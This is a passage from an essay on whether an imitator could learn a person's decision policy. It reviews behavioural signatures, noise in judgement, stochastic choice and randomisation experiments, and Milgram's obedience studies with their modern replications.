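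They were correlated. One child, number 9, was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult warned him, and less aggressive than average when another child approached him in a friendly way. His two profiles correlated at .89. Child 28 was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way and not especially so when warned, with a correlation of .49. The averages for the whole group were lower:

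| Behaviour | Stability over all five situations | Stability over the three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | not available | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | .19 | .20 |

There is no figure for physical aggression over all five situations because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after praise. The .08 and .20 in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. But for aggression and compliance, children had their own patterns even across the unpleasant situations, which one might expect them to treat alike.

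The .47 for the camp profiles and the .23 for honesty measure different things, so they do not show that patterns are twice as stable as traits. The honesty figure compares the ranking of many children on one test with their ranking on another, while the camp figure compares the shape of one child's profile with the shape of the same child's profile later. The camp figure also rests on many hours of observation for each half of the data, so the signature, too, has to be averaged over many observations within each kind of situation. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the observations would raise .47 to about .64, which would still leave a good deal of a child's profile uncertain after a whole summer of close observation.

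### How the cognitive-affective system works

To explain such patterns, Mischel and Shoda propose that a personality is a network of mental units. The units are a person's ways of interpreting events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and the skills and plans she can put into action. The process runs roughly as follows, with a child like number 9 as an invented illustration:

1. The child notices certain features of a situation. An adult comes over and speaks sharply to him.
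2. He interprets them. He takes the warning as an insult, where another child would take it as a reminder of the rules.
3. The interpretation activates some units and suppresses others. He feels angry and expects unfair treatment, and his wish to please the adult fades.
4. The active units trigger a plan that he knows how to carry out, so he shouts.
5. His shouting changes the situation. The adult sends him away from the group, and this new event passes through the same network.

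Different units are active from moment to moment, but the connections between them stay much the same unless the person learns, develops or changes biochemically. A child with different connections would respond to the same warning differently, and fairly regularly so.

Mischel and Shoda tested whether such a network could produce the observed patterns by simulating 100 people, each with their own connections, in 15 situations. The simulated people's profiles had an average stability of .66, and 90 of the 100 were above .20. Little can be concluded from the size of these numbers, because the researchers chose how much unpredictability to include. A more informative result is that some simulated people behaved at a higher level than others across situations, although the program contained no unit for a general trait. The stable averages that Epstein and Fleeson describe could therefore be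 a by-product of many particular reactions, so they don't show that people have general dispositions such as aggressiveness.

The theory comes closest to giving a person a fixed policy, because it describes a rule for each situation as well as a total. But Mischel and Shoda count moods and thoughts, which an observer can't see, as part of the situation that the network responds to, and they mention that finding a coin in the street can change a person's feelings. They accept that a person's inner state is never quite the same twice, even in the same office with the same colleague, which limits how well outside events can predict behaviour. So the network could be fixed and claim (b) could still fail for anyone who records only the outward situation. An imitator with such a record would at best learn how often the person does each thing in each kind of situation.

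To predict behaviour in a new situation, an imitator using signatures must know which features matter to the person and whether the situation has them. If warnings from adults set the child off, the signature should carry over from a camp counsellor to a schoolteacher. This makes signatures more useful than a list of local traits tied to particular places. But the imitator can't use a signature to predict the response to a kind of event it doesn't include. For that, it would need the network behind the signature, which a record of behaviour doesn't uniquely determine.

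People also differ in how stable their behavioural signatures are. Mischel and Shoda went back to the study of conscientiousness among 63 college students and found that profile stability was nearly .5 for those who thought of themselves as consistent and trivial for those who thought of themselves as inconsistent. Asking people how consistent they are might therefore help an imitator identify whose patterns are worth learning, at least for conscientiousness in college.

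How a person's traits shift from one situation to another matters about as much as their average level. Lakey describes a study of Dutch and Italian students in which differences between people, differences between situations and people's particular reactions to situations each accounted for about 12% of the variance in the five main personality traits. In a follow-up with Dutch students that added ratings by peers, the figures were about 20% for people, 12% for situations and 20% for particular reactions. On the later figures, an imitator given only a person's average would account for a fifth of the variance. One that was also given her reactions to every situation and the effect each situation has on everyone would account for about half.

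Philosophers such as Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell have used the cognitive-affective model to defend Aristotle against situationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the model doesn't settle the dispute, since the clusters of beliefs, desires and feelings it describes could be active across many situations or only a few, and could be good or bad. The entry also cites the psychologist John Johnson's complaint that the model mostly relabels desires, beliefs and abilities that common sense already recognises. Johnson's complaint matters less for an imitator than for a science of personality, because common-sense psychology may be enough to predict a great deal, and the children's profiles are stable whatever theory explains them.

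### Mixed traits

The philosopher Christian Miller uses ideas like these to argue that most people have global traits that are neither virtues nor vices. Each of these "mixed traits" consists of some morally good dispositions and some morally bad ones. For example, a woman might want to relieve other people's pain but also have a strong fear of looking foolish, the kind that Sabini and Silver describe. Her behaviour is inconsistent, because she helps when alone and holds back beside an unconcerned stranger, but she has the same wish and the same fear at the office, on the street and at family dinners.

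If people have mixed traits, claim (c) holds for their dispositions but not for their acts. On this account, the situationists' evidence shows that most people lack virtues such as compassion, and lasting features of the person explain that evidence. Like Kamtekar's appeal to a person's outlook, this explanation could be made to fit any conduct. It makes predictions only if we identify a person's dispositions in one set of situations and use them to forecast her behaviour in another.

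If that worked, an imitator would need to observe her far less. The imitator could learn from other people which wishes and fears commonly affect helping, and from her record only how strong each one is in her, instead of learning separately what she does in each combination of circumstances. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Kuper and colleagues had little success in using people's trait scores to explain their particular reactions to situations. But they used personality traits, which are broader than a wish to relieve pain or a fear of looking foolish, so narrower dispositions might still predict better.

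## The case that human decisions are noisy

Some variation in a person's behaviour remains after psychologists subtract her average, the general effect of the situation and her own reaction to it. In their book about such variation, *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that judgements vary far more than people realise, both between people who ought to agree and within one person. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman recalls that he had studied bias all his life when he saw how much insurance underwriters differed in judging exactly the same thing, and how little people knew about it.

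### Bias and the parts of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* explains the difference between bias and noise with teams of friends shooting at a target. A noisy team's shots scatter, while a biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, so we can guess where its next shot will go.

With numbers, bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of errors around that average. Write each error as B + e, where B is the bias and e is a deviation that averages zero. The average of (B + e)² is B² + 2B × (average of e) + (average of e²), and the middle term is zero, so:

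mean squared error = bias² + noise²

When several people judge several cases, the noise also divides into parts:

noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another on average. Stable pattern noise comes from people's lasting reactions to particular kinds of case. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgement of the same case, caused by something other than the case. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

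Suppose two insurance assessors each estimate the cost of repairing two houses, one damaged by fire and one by flood. Months later they assess the same files again without recognising them. The figures are invented, in thousands of pounds:

| | Fire, first time | Fire, second time | Flood, first time | Flood, second time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 27 | 29 | 24 | 26 | 26.5 |
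| Assessor B | 21 | 23 | 26 | 28 | 24.5 |
| True cost | 24 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24.5 |

- Bias: the average estimate is 25 for the fire and 26 for the flood, 1 too high both times. Bias² is 1.
- Level noise: A's average is 1 above the overall average of 25.5, and B's is 1 below it. Level noise² is 1.
- Stable pattern noise: with an average of 25 for the fire and A's habit of going 1 higher, we would expect 26 from her, but she averages 28. For the flood we would expect 27, and she averages 25. B departs by 2 in the opposite directions. Pattern noise² is 4.
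- Occasion noise: every estimate is 1 away from that assessor's own average for that house. Occasion noise² is 1.

The total is 7, which is also what we get by squaring the eight errors and averaging them.

Only occasion noise threatens the idea that one person has a fixed policy. Level noise and pattern noise are differences between people, and they match the traits and if-then signatures that defenders of personality describe. The insurer wants to eliminate all three kinds of noise, because a customer's settlement shouldn't depend on who picks up the file. An imitator of A has to reproduce A's level and pattern noise. If it always answered 24 for the fire, its estimate would be correct, but its average squared distance from A's answers would be 17, compared with 1 if it always answered 28.

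As with the anxiety scores in Lakey's table, we need a second round to separate A's lasting view of fires from chance. We need the true costs only to calculate the bias. Kahneman and his co-authors accept that their error equation doesn't apply to evaluative judgements, such as what sentence a crime deserves, because those have no true value. But a person can still contradict herself about them, so occasion noise is a problem for someone imitating her moral decisions as well as her estimates.

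### The logit rule

Economists and psychologists had studied inconsistent choices long before the book. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people the same bets many times and found that people accepted a bet more often the more it was worth to them. In a 1969 study, Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between, and many people gave different answers to the same question.

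Random utility models describe this behaviour by adding a chance term to the value of each option. A person chooses A over B if u(A) − u(B) + ε > 0, where u is the value she places on an option and ε varies from one choice to the next. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a closely related rule, by which the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total value on offer: P(A) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). If we write v as exp(b × u) and divide through by v(A), we get the logit rule:

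P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b d))

Here d is the difference in value between the two options, and b is how strongly the person responds to that difference. If b is zero, she is equally likely to choose either option, and if b is very large, she almost always chooses the better one.

Suppose a person chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, and we ask her twice. She can say A and then B, or B and then A, and if her answers are independent, each order has probability p(1 − p). The chance that her answers differ is therefore 2p(1 − p). At p = .9 it is 2 × .9 × .1, or 18%. With three independent answers, the chance that they are not all the same is 3p(1 − p).

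| b × d | Probability of choosing A | Two answers differ | Three answers are not all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | .73 | 39% | 59% |
| 2.2 | .90 | 18% | 27% |
| 4.6 | .99 | 2% | 3% |

So someone who strongly favours an option will still contradict herself fairly often. As long as b and d stay the same, she satisfies claim (b), that her probabilities don't change with circumstances.

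The formula assumes that the two answers are independent, and that assumption can hide a failure of claim (b). Imagine one person who chooses A with probability .5 every day, and another who chooses A with probability .9 on half of her days and .1 on the other half. If we ask each of them the same question on two randomly chosen days, both will contradict themselves 50% of the time. If we ask twice on the same day, the first person still contradicts herself 50% of the time, but the second does so only 18% of the time.

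To show that a person's decisions are noisy, the probabilities also have to describe that one person's choices. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes choices that vary within one person from choices that look random because different people want different things. If 90% of a crowd choose A, each person in it may still make the same choice every time.

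### Error around a settled preference

The logit rule describes how often people's choices vary but doesn't explain why. The simplest explanation is that people know what they want and sometimes fail to choose it. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models this by assuming that each person considers a certain amount of money as good as a given gamble. When she chooses between the gamble and a sum of money, she compares the sum with that amount plus a random error that averages zero.

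The best evidence for this view is that people contradict themselves mostly when the options are nearly equal in value to them, as the logit rule predicts. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic* (2025), Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs, and repeated each pair four times in random order. They estimated each student's risk tolerance from 20 other pairs, so the estimate didn't depend on the repeated choices. Students chose the same lottery all four times in 81% of cases. Across the 37 pairs, consistency correlated with the estimated difference in value at .71.

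This pattern doesn't show that her preference is stable. In another version of random utility theory, the values change from moment to moment with mood, information or the wording of the question. Each choice then reflects what the person wanted at the time, so it isn't an error.

### Imprecise computation

Many psychologists and neuroscientists attribute the variation to the calculations that produce a choice. In the drift-diffusion model, a running total of evidence starts at zero. At every instant it changes by an amount proportional to d, the difference in value between options A and B, plus random noise. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold +a, and B when it reaches −a.

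If k is the strength of the pull towards the better option and the noise has a variance of 1, the probability of choosing A in the continuous-time version is 1 / (1 + exp(−2kad)). This is the logit rule with b = 2ka. Someone in a hurry might halve her threshold, a, which halves b. Her chance of choosing an option she would otherwise choose 90% of the time then falls to 75%. Claim (b) is then false of her, although her preferences haven't changed.

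Experiments support the idea that much of the noise arises in the calculation. *Noise in Cognition* describes a task in which participants combined several visual cues to work out the correct response. Errors could arise when they saw the cues, combined them, or responded. Noise in combining the cues, which built up with each additional cue, explained almost all departures from ideal performance. A calculation that is wrong in the same way every time could in principle also produce such departures, so the result doesn't establish that the process is random.

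*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* tested whether overlooked features of a game caused seemingly random choices. People played identical games more than once, and if such a feature had caused a choice, they should tend to make that choice again. The study attributes only about 14% of the variability to these features. The rest is random only in the sense that the game doesn't explain it, so it would include any effects of changes in a player's attention or mood.

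A single number for sharpness, b, may also combine several processes. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, participants chose more variably but learned more precisely in one of three conditions than in the other two. An imitator that fitted only b to their choices would miss the more precise learning.

### Deliberate randomising

People may also vary their answers on purpose. In 1985 the economist Mark Machina suggested that someone might prefer a mixture of two gambles to either one. Standard expected utility theory rules this out, because under it the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its parts.

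*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) tested the idea on eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who chose between pairs of lotteries. In the first part, each of ten questions came up three times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students were told in advance. The experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen round, so nobody could collect payoffs from both lotteries by switching between them.

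When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did when the repetitions were in a row. Nearly all of the changes were on four questions where neither option was clearly better. In one of these, the first lottery paid 38 tokens with a probability of three quarters and 77 otherwise, and the second paid 16 or 94 with equal chances. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

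In some rounds, Agranov and Ortoleva also let the students pay one token, or five cents, to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. Of the students who varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify. On the hard questions, the median student took 7 seconds over the first repetition in a row and 2 seconds over each of the next two, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Students seem to have planned their answers during the first repetition and then carried out the plan.

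The result also held outside ordinary lotteries. When 57 other students chose three times in a row between $13 for each of three people and $17 for themselves, $27 for one stranger and $1 for another, 42% changed their answer at least once. Half of a group of 26 varied their answers even when the stakes were ten times as high.

These experiments rule out the other explanations only if mood and evidence stay fixed from one repetition to the next. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data don't rule out a new random shock each time. Telling people that a question will come up three times may also suggest that the experimenter expects varied answers. But neither objection easily explains why somebody would pay for a coin toss.

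### Recent tests

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed Agranov and Ortoleva's data and found that the hard questions were also the ones with close values. The expected payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so the logit rule predicts most of the difference between them. One question fits the rule poorly. One lottery paid 17 or 18 tokens and the other always paid 17, so the expected payoffs differed by only half a token. Yet hardly anyone varied their choice, presumably because the first lottery was at least as good whatever happened. It therefore seems to matter how hard two options are to compare, as well as how close they are in value.

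In the second half of their Zurich experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let students choose a mixture directly, by picking an urn in which zero to four of the four balls stood for a given lottery. If students had been mixing on purpose when they earlier faced the same choice four times, their choices should have matched the proportions they picked. In the 945 cases in which a student picked a true mixture, the proportions matched only 15% of the time. On these figures, even someone who drew at random in the proportions she wanted would match about 41% of the time, since four draws often miss the target. In 61% of the cases, the student had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times. So most of the students' earlier inconsistency can't have been an attempt to carry out the mixtures they later asked for.

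The same researchers found that 221 people chose to pay for a coin toss only 4.5% of the time, but 25% of them paid at least once. That is fairly close to Agranov and Ortoleva's 29%, which also counts people who ever paid, so both experiments found that a minority will sometimes pay to randomise.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, devised a different test and ran it online with 900 people. Participants built their preferred mixture of two lotteries and later chose between that mixture and one of the original lotteries. Someone who really wanted a 70–30 mixture should choose it when it is offered again, while someone who only leaned towards the first lottery should again put most of the weight on that lottery. In the version with a slider, 15% of the mixtures fitted a real preference for mixing and 76% fitted a noisy preference.

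These figures should be compared with chance, because the two explanations don't cover equal shares of the possible answers. Adeney calculates that random answers in the second part would produce 18% and 69%. The evidence against a widespread taste for mixing is therefore strong, but the figure for noisy preferences is only modestly above chance.

In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the original design with 109 students in Rome and new lotteries. Answers varied on 38% of the hard pairs when repetitions were far apart and on 27% when they were in a row. Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to inattention and most of the remaining variation to deliberate mixing. But students saw each pair four times when repetitions were far apart and only three times when they were in a row, which gave them fewer chances to vary. If the percentages count pairs on which a student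 varied at least once, this difference alone would take someone with constant choice probabilities from 38% to about 30%, so much of the drop may have nothing to do with attention.

The three explanations can all be true. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, accept that preferences vary and that people make mistakes, and claim only that the desire to randomise is another cause. In one experiment they describe, people answered each question 20 times. Some varied their answers in every kind of task and others always gave the same answer, which suggests that deliberate randomising is partly a lasting feature of the person. They also report that 14% of applicants to German universities submitted inconsistent rankings at the same moment, although they had no strategic reason to. On the newer evidence, noise probably explains most ordinary inconsistency, and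 some people deliberately randomise when facing hard choices.

### What an imitator should do with the noise

Suppose a person has chosen A nine times out of ten. If the one choice of B was an error, an imitator should always choose A, because that would represent her preferences better than her own record does. Adeney draws a similar conclusion for policy, that people gain more from the option they choose most often than from a mixture.

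If she chose B on purpose, an imitator that always chooses A misrepresents her. The travel agent who varies her clients' restaurants does so on purpose, and someone who likes to divide her giving may too. The 2022 overview cites a field experiment in which potential donors gave 20% more when they could toss a coin between two charities. An imitator that sent every donation to the favourite would remove an option that mattered to them.

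Noise from imprecise computation is harder to deal with. If a person is roughly calculating a value she already holds, removing the noise gives the answer she would reach with more time and care. But if she forms her preference only as she chooses, there may be no settled answer to recover.

Even if a person has a settled preference, her most frequent choice may not be the one she prefers when her errors are lopsided. Suppose she values A more than B by 1, and the error added to that difference is −2 with probability .6 and +3 with probability .4. The errors average zero, yet she will choose B 60% of the time. Adeney's test rules this out by assuming symmetrical noise, but nobody can check that assumption from a list of her choices.

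Predicting a person's choices well doesn't explain why some of them are random. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) reports that a person's past choices help predict her decisions about risk, delay and sharing money, but it doesn't claim to identify why any particular response was random. Finding out would require asking her a question several times while telling her it was the same question, offering her a coin toss, or giving her back a mixture of options she had made earlier. The records an imitator learns from, such as a nurse's past decisions, seldom include such tests.

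## How much obedience depends on the situation

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the best-known evidence that changing a situation can change what most people do. They tested each person only once, so they also show how little a single decision reveals about the person who made it.

Milgram ran his obedience experiments between August 1961 and May 1962, mostly at Yale University. Each volunteer, usually a man, thought he was helping with a study of memory. He became the "teacher", and an actor posing as a second volunteer became the "learner". The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and had to press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator after each mistake. The switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels that rose from a light shock to a dangerous one. The learner received no shocks, but as the voltage rose he grunted, protested and screamed, and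 finally went silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

In experiment 5, in which the learner also mentioned heart trouble, 26 of 40 teachers (65%) pressed every switch. Milgram ran 23 versions, with 20 or 40 volunteers in each. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) gives the result of every version, checked against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. The table compares some of the versions with experiment 2, in which the learner sat in another room and cried out.

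| Experiment | What differed from experiment 2 | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| 1 | The learner did not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 3 | The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| 4 | The teacher held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| 13 | Someone else pressed the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| 24 | The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
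| 18 | The experimenter left, leaving a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| 19 | The experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| 14 | The teacher chose the shocks himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| 15 | Two experimenters disagreed about going on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| 7 | Two fellow teachers (actors) refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| 9 | Two fellow teachers (actors) urged him on | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

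In two further versions, obeying the experimenter meant stopping, and in one of these the learner himself urged the teacher to continue. All 20 teachers in each version stopped before 450 volts, so the volunteers weren't looking for a chance to hurt somebody.

Results from groups this small vary a good deal by chance. Experiments 5 and 6 used the same script with different actors, yet 65% obeyed in one and 50% in the other. A gap between two groups of 40 has to be a little over 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Most of the differences in the table between experiment 2 and the others are that large, but the small rise when peers urged the teacher on is not.

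Haslam and colleagues got round the problem by pooling 21 versions, leaving out the two in which obeying meant stopping. Of 740 teachers, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts, so most of Milgram's subjects disobeyed at some point. They then coded each version on 14 features and estimated how each feature changed the odds of obeying when the others stayed the same. Eight features mattered. Obedience fell when:

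- the experimenter left the level of shock to the teachers;
- fellow teachers refused;
- two experimenters gave conflicting orders;
- the experimenter was out of the room;
- the learner was physically closer;
- the learner was a friend or relative.

Obedience rose when someone else pressed the switches and, more surprisingly, when the orders came from another volunteer instead of a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that the result for volunteers is unreliable, because the features overlap and a simple comparison showed no such difference. The largest effects came from letting the teachers choose the shock level, which cut the odds of obeying to about a sixteenth, and from defiant peers, who cut them to about a twelfth. The teacher's sex, the learner's heart trouble and the prestige of the building made no reliable difference.

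By their counts, the differences between the 21 versions account for a little over a fifth of the variance in whether a teacher obeyed. The rest is variation among people in the same version, even though Milgram designed the versions to raise or lower obedience. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's classic studies, cites an account by Russell in which Milgram repeatedly adjusted his procedure to produce more compliance. So the basic rate of 65% shows how much obedience a carefully built situation can produce, but it is a poor guide to how often people follow harmful orders.

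### What one test per person can show

The 65% obedience rate could mean that about two thirds of people always obey in this situation and the rest never do, or that everybody obeys about two times in three. Any mixture of the two fits equally well, because the experiment measures only the average of people's probabilities of obeying. In the first case, an imitator of one teacher has to find out whether that teacher obeys or refuses, and then always do the same. In the second, the imitator should obey about two times in three, whoever the teacher is.

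Testing everyone twice would distinguish a population in which everyone has the same probability of obeying from one in which some people always obey and the rest never do. If each person's two decisions were independent, the share of people who obeyed both times would be the average of p², where p is a person's own probability of obeying. That average equals .65² plus the variance of p, which is 42% in the first case and 65% in the second. But nobody can run this test properly, because a subject who has learned what the experiment is about can't repeat it without knowing.

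Personality measures reveal little about how much people differ in their probability of obeying, p. If a trait predicts who obeys, p can't be the same for everyone. But when 65% of people obey, a correlation of .3 implies only that the variance of p is at least .3² × .65 × .35, or about .02. The share who would obey twice is then at least 44%, compared with 42% if everyone had the same p.

The 30 decisions in each session also give some evidence about whether teachers were equally likely to quit at every switch. A teacher with a constant 1.4% chance of quitting at each switch would have a 65% chance of reaching the end. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* describes a version in which 65% of teachers reached the end, at 450 volts, but every teacher went to 300 volts, the 20th switch. If 40 teachers each had that constant chance of quitting, the probability that none would stop in the first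 20 switches would be about 1 in 100,000. Teachers evidently quit in response to particular events, but it is unknown whether the same teacher would respond the same way on another day.

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar makes a related complaint in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), that designs like Milgram's record at most one event per person, the moment the volunteer stops. Her work on brain activity needs several decisions from each person. Giving someone many orders in one session yields an individual rate of refusal, but the decisions are not independent, since someone who has refused once may keep refusing in order to be consistent.

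We can learn more about individuals by comparing obedience rates between versions than from the rate in any one version. As with the coin in the phone booth, the average size of the shift in people's probabilities of obeying must be at least as large as the gap in rates between two randomly assigned groups, and it is larger if some people shifted in the opposite direction.

Obedience fell from 62.5% in experiment 2 to 10% in experiment 7, where two peers refused. If each person would always do the same thing in the same version, then between 52.5% and 62.5% of people would obey alone but refuse beside two peers who refuse. At most 10% would obey in both versions, and between 27.5% and 37.5% would refuse in both. Because the groups were small, the true gap could be as low as 35 points, which is still large.

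This reasoning depends on random assignment, but Milgram ran his versions one after another over ten months. People who volunteered in the autumn may have differed from those who volunteered in the spring. Such differences could plausibly produce a gap of 10 points, but a gap of 50 is much harder to explain that way.

How far these shifts count against a fixed policy depends on what changed. When two experimenters disagree, the teacher learns that the study may not require him to go on. When his peers refuse, he learns that other people think the shocks are wrong. These features belong to the situation, so a regular response to them is compatible with a fixed policy. But the shocks are no less painful when the experimenter leaves the room. If we treat his presence as a circumstance, the fall in obedience from 62.5% to 22.5% is evidence against claim (b), that a person's probabilities stay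 the same whatever the circumstances. If we instead count his presence as part of the situation, an imitator has to know whether anybody was watching when the person made each recorded decision.

### What the teachers thought they were doing

Some subjects doubted that the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) reexamined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, subjects who fully believed they were inflicting pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. If belief made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 190 attempts. The website The Stream quotes Perry as saying that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

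PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier study of recordings of 91 conversations held straight after Milgram's sessions. Most of the obedient subjects justified continuing by saying they had believed the learner was not really being harmed.

People who continued to 450 volts despite a man's screams have an obvious reason to say that they never believed the shocks were real, so these statements may exaggerate their doubt. Obedience could also have caused the disbelief, if people who continued persuaded themselves that they were doing no harm. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, argue that disbelief can't easily explain what people did in the experiments and their many replications, and that it fits badly with what subjects reported about their experience.

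Caspar's work partly supports them. In her experiments on how coercive orders affect people, which include sending real shocks to another person, only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed her. The shocks are only mildly painful, though, so the volunteers may have reasonably decided that little was at stake.

Even if only some subjects doubted the shocks, their records could mislead an imitator. A teacher who thinks the learner is acting is responding to a different situation from one who thinks the learner is dying, but if both press the last switch, their records look the same. An imitator that learned from the doubter's record might hurt somebody in a case where the doubter, knowing the pain was real, would have stopped.

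A more recent challenge comes from a *Political Psychology* paper by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. They listened to recordings of 136 sessions from four versions close to the standard one, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer.

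None of the obedient teachers followed this procedure all the way through. They always pressed the switch, but they skipped or spoiled some other step in 48.4% of sequences on average. Most often they read the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't have heard it. Teachers who eventually refused broke the procedure in 30.6% of sequences before they stopped.

Part of that gap may come from timing, because violations became much more common once the learner began to protest and stayed common until the last shock. Teachers who quit missed some or all of that stretch, so their lower average doesn't show that they were more careful at the same voltage. We also can't tell from the recordings whether the obedient teachers were panicking, forgetting or trying not to hear.

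Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the teachers were not willingly serving an orderly scientific study, because the procedure had largely broken down. The experimenter rarely corrected teachers who broke the rules, which Kaposi and Sumeghy see as a form of coercion. He also broke the rules himself, and Haslam and colleagues note that he often went beyond the four standard prompts. Teachers may therefore have been under quite different pressure, and some of the variance between people in the same version may come from differences in their situations.

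### Replications that stop at 150 volts

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure. In 2006 Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University ran a version that stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, and found obedience "only slightly lower" than Milgram had, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*.

A Polish group has used the shortened procedure several times. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, noted that Milgram's "teachers" never taught the learner anything. They had half of their 80 volunteers teach the learner for eight minutes before testing him. Of those who taught first, 31 of 40 (77.5%) pressed all ten switches, compared with 36 of 40 (90%) in the usual arrangement. The experimenters had told everyone at least three times that they could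 leave and keep their payment.

The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 130 people in each group to be likely to detect a real gap of that size. In one of the study's own Bayesian tests, the data were about seven times as likely if teaching made no difference as if it did. The stronger result is that volunteers who had taught the learner needed more prompting to continue.

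In a further experiment with 80 Polish volunteers, 88% obeyed a female professor up to the tenth switch and 90% obeyed a male one (Petrova, 2026, *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*). Another of the group's studies, summarised in FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, found that neither the location nor the stated purpose of the research significantly changed how far people went.

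A study that stops at 150 volts can show only the maximum share of people who would have obeyed all the way to 450 volts. Anyone who refuses before 150 would not have reached 450, but any number of those who reach 150 might have stopped before 450. In the version of Milgram's experiment in which everyone went to 300 volts, stopping at 150 would have shown 100% obedience and missed the 35% who refused later. Grzyb and Dolinski also removed the learner's final cry, a demand to be let out, so their volunteers never had to ignore it.

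Rates near 90% also leave little room to detect anything that raises obedience. The experiments do show that, half a century later and in another country, most people still begin and will give several apparently painful shocks when asked. An imitator in a situation like this can fairly safely use the average person's behaviour at the start as a guide, but how the average person would behave at 450 volts today is an open question.

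### What people expect of themselves

Milgram also described the experiment to psychiatrists and laypeople and asked how many subjects would obey. According to Haslam and colleagues, the actual rate of 62.5% was 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate, which puts that estimate at about one in 800.

Where no record of a person's behaviour exists, an imitator may have to rely on forecasts like these, though it could also ask her what she would do. In *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) showed 564 Poles a six-minute video that explained the experiment without giving the results. Participants then named the last switch that the average person would press, followed by the last one they would press themselves.

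| | Average person | Themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of Milgram's experiment | 161 volts | 94 volts |
| Had heard of it (89 people) | 203 volts | 111 volts |

In a group like this, people's forecasts for themselves should on average match their forecasts for the average person. Their forecasts for themselves were much lower, and the gap was larger among those who already knew about Milgram. Knowing the results raised people's estimates for others, but the small difference in their estimates for themselves could have been due to chance.

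The laboratory results suggest that people's forecasts about themselves were the wrong ones, though the comparison alone doesn't show this. Given how low the averages are, at most about two thirds of these people can have expected to reach 150 volts, whereas about 90% of volunteers in the Polish laboratory actually reached it. The match is rough, because the volunteers were different people and had chosen to come to a laboratory. Some of those who said they would refuse early no doubt would have. But as a group, people didn't know their own policy in this situation, and learning how others behaved in it didn't correct them.

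If people can't forecast their own conduct under unfamiliar pressure, an imitator trained on what they say they would do will copy how they like to think of themselves. In Milgram's situation, the imitator would then behave better than the person. Some people might prefer that, but it would be a mistake to call it an imitation of the person.

### Why the teachers obeyed

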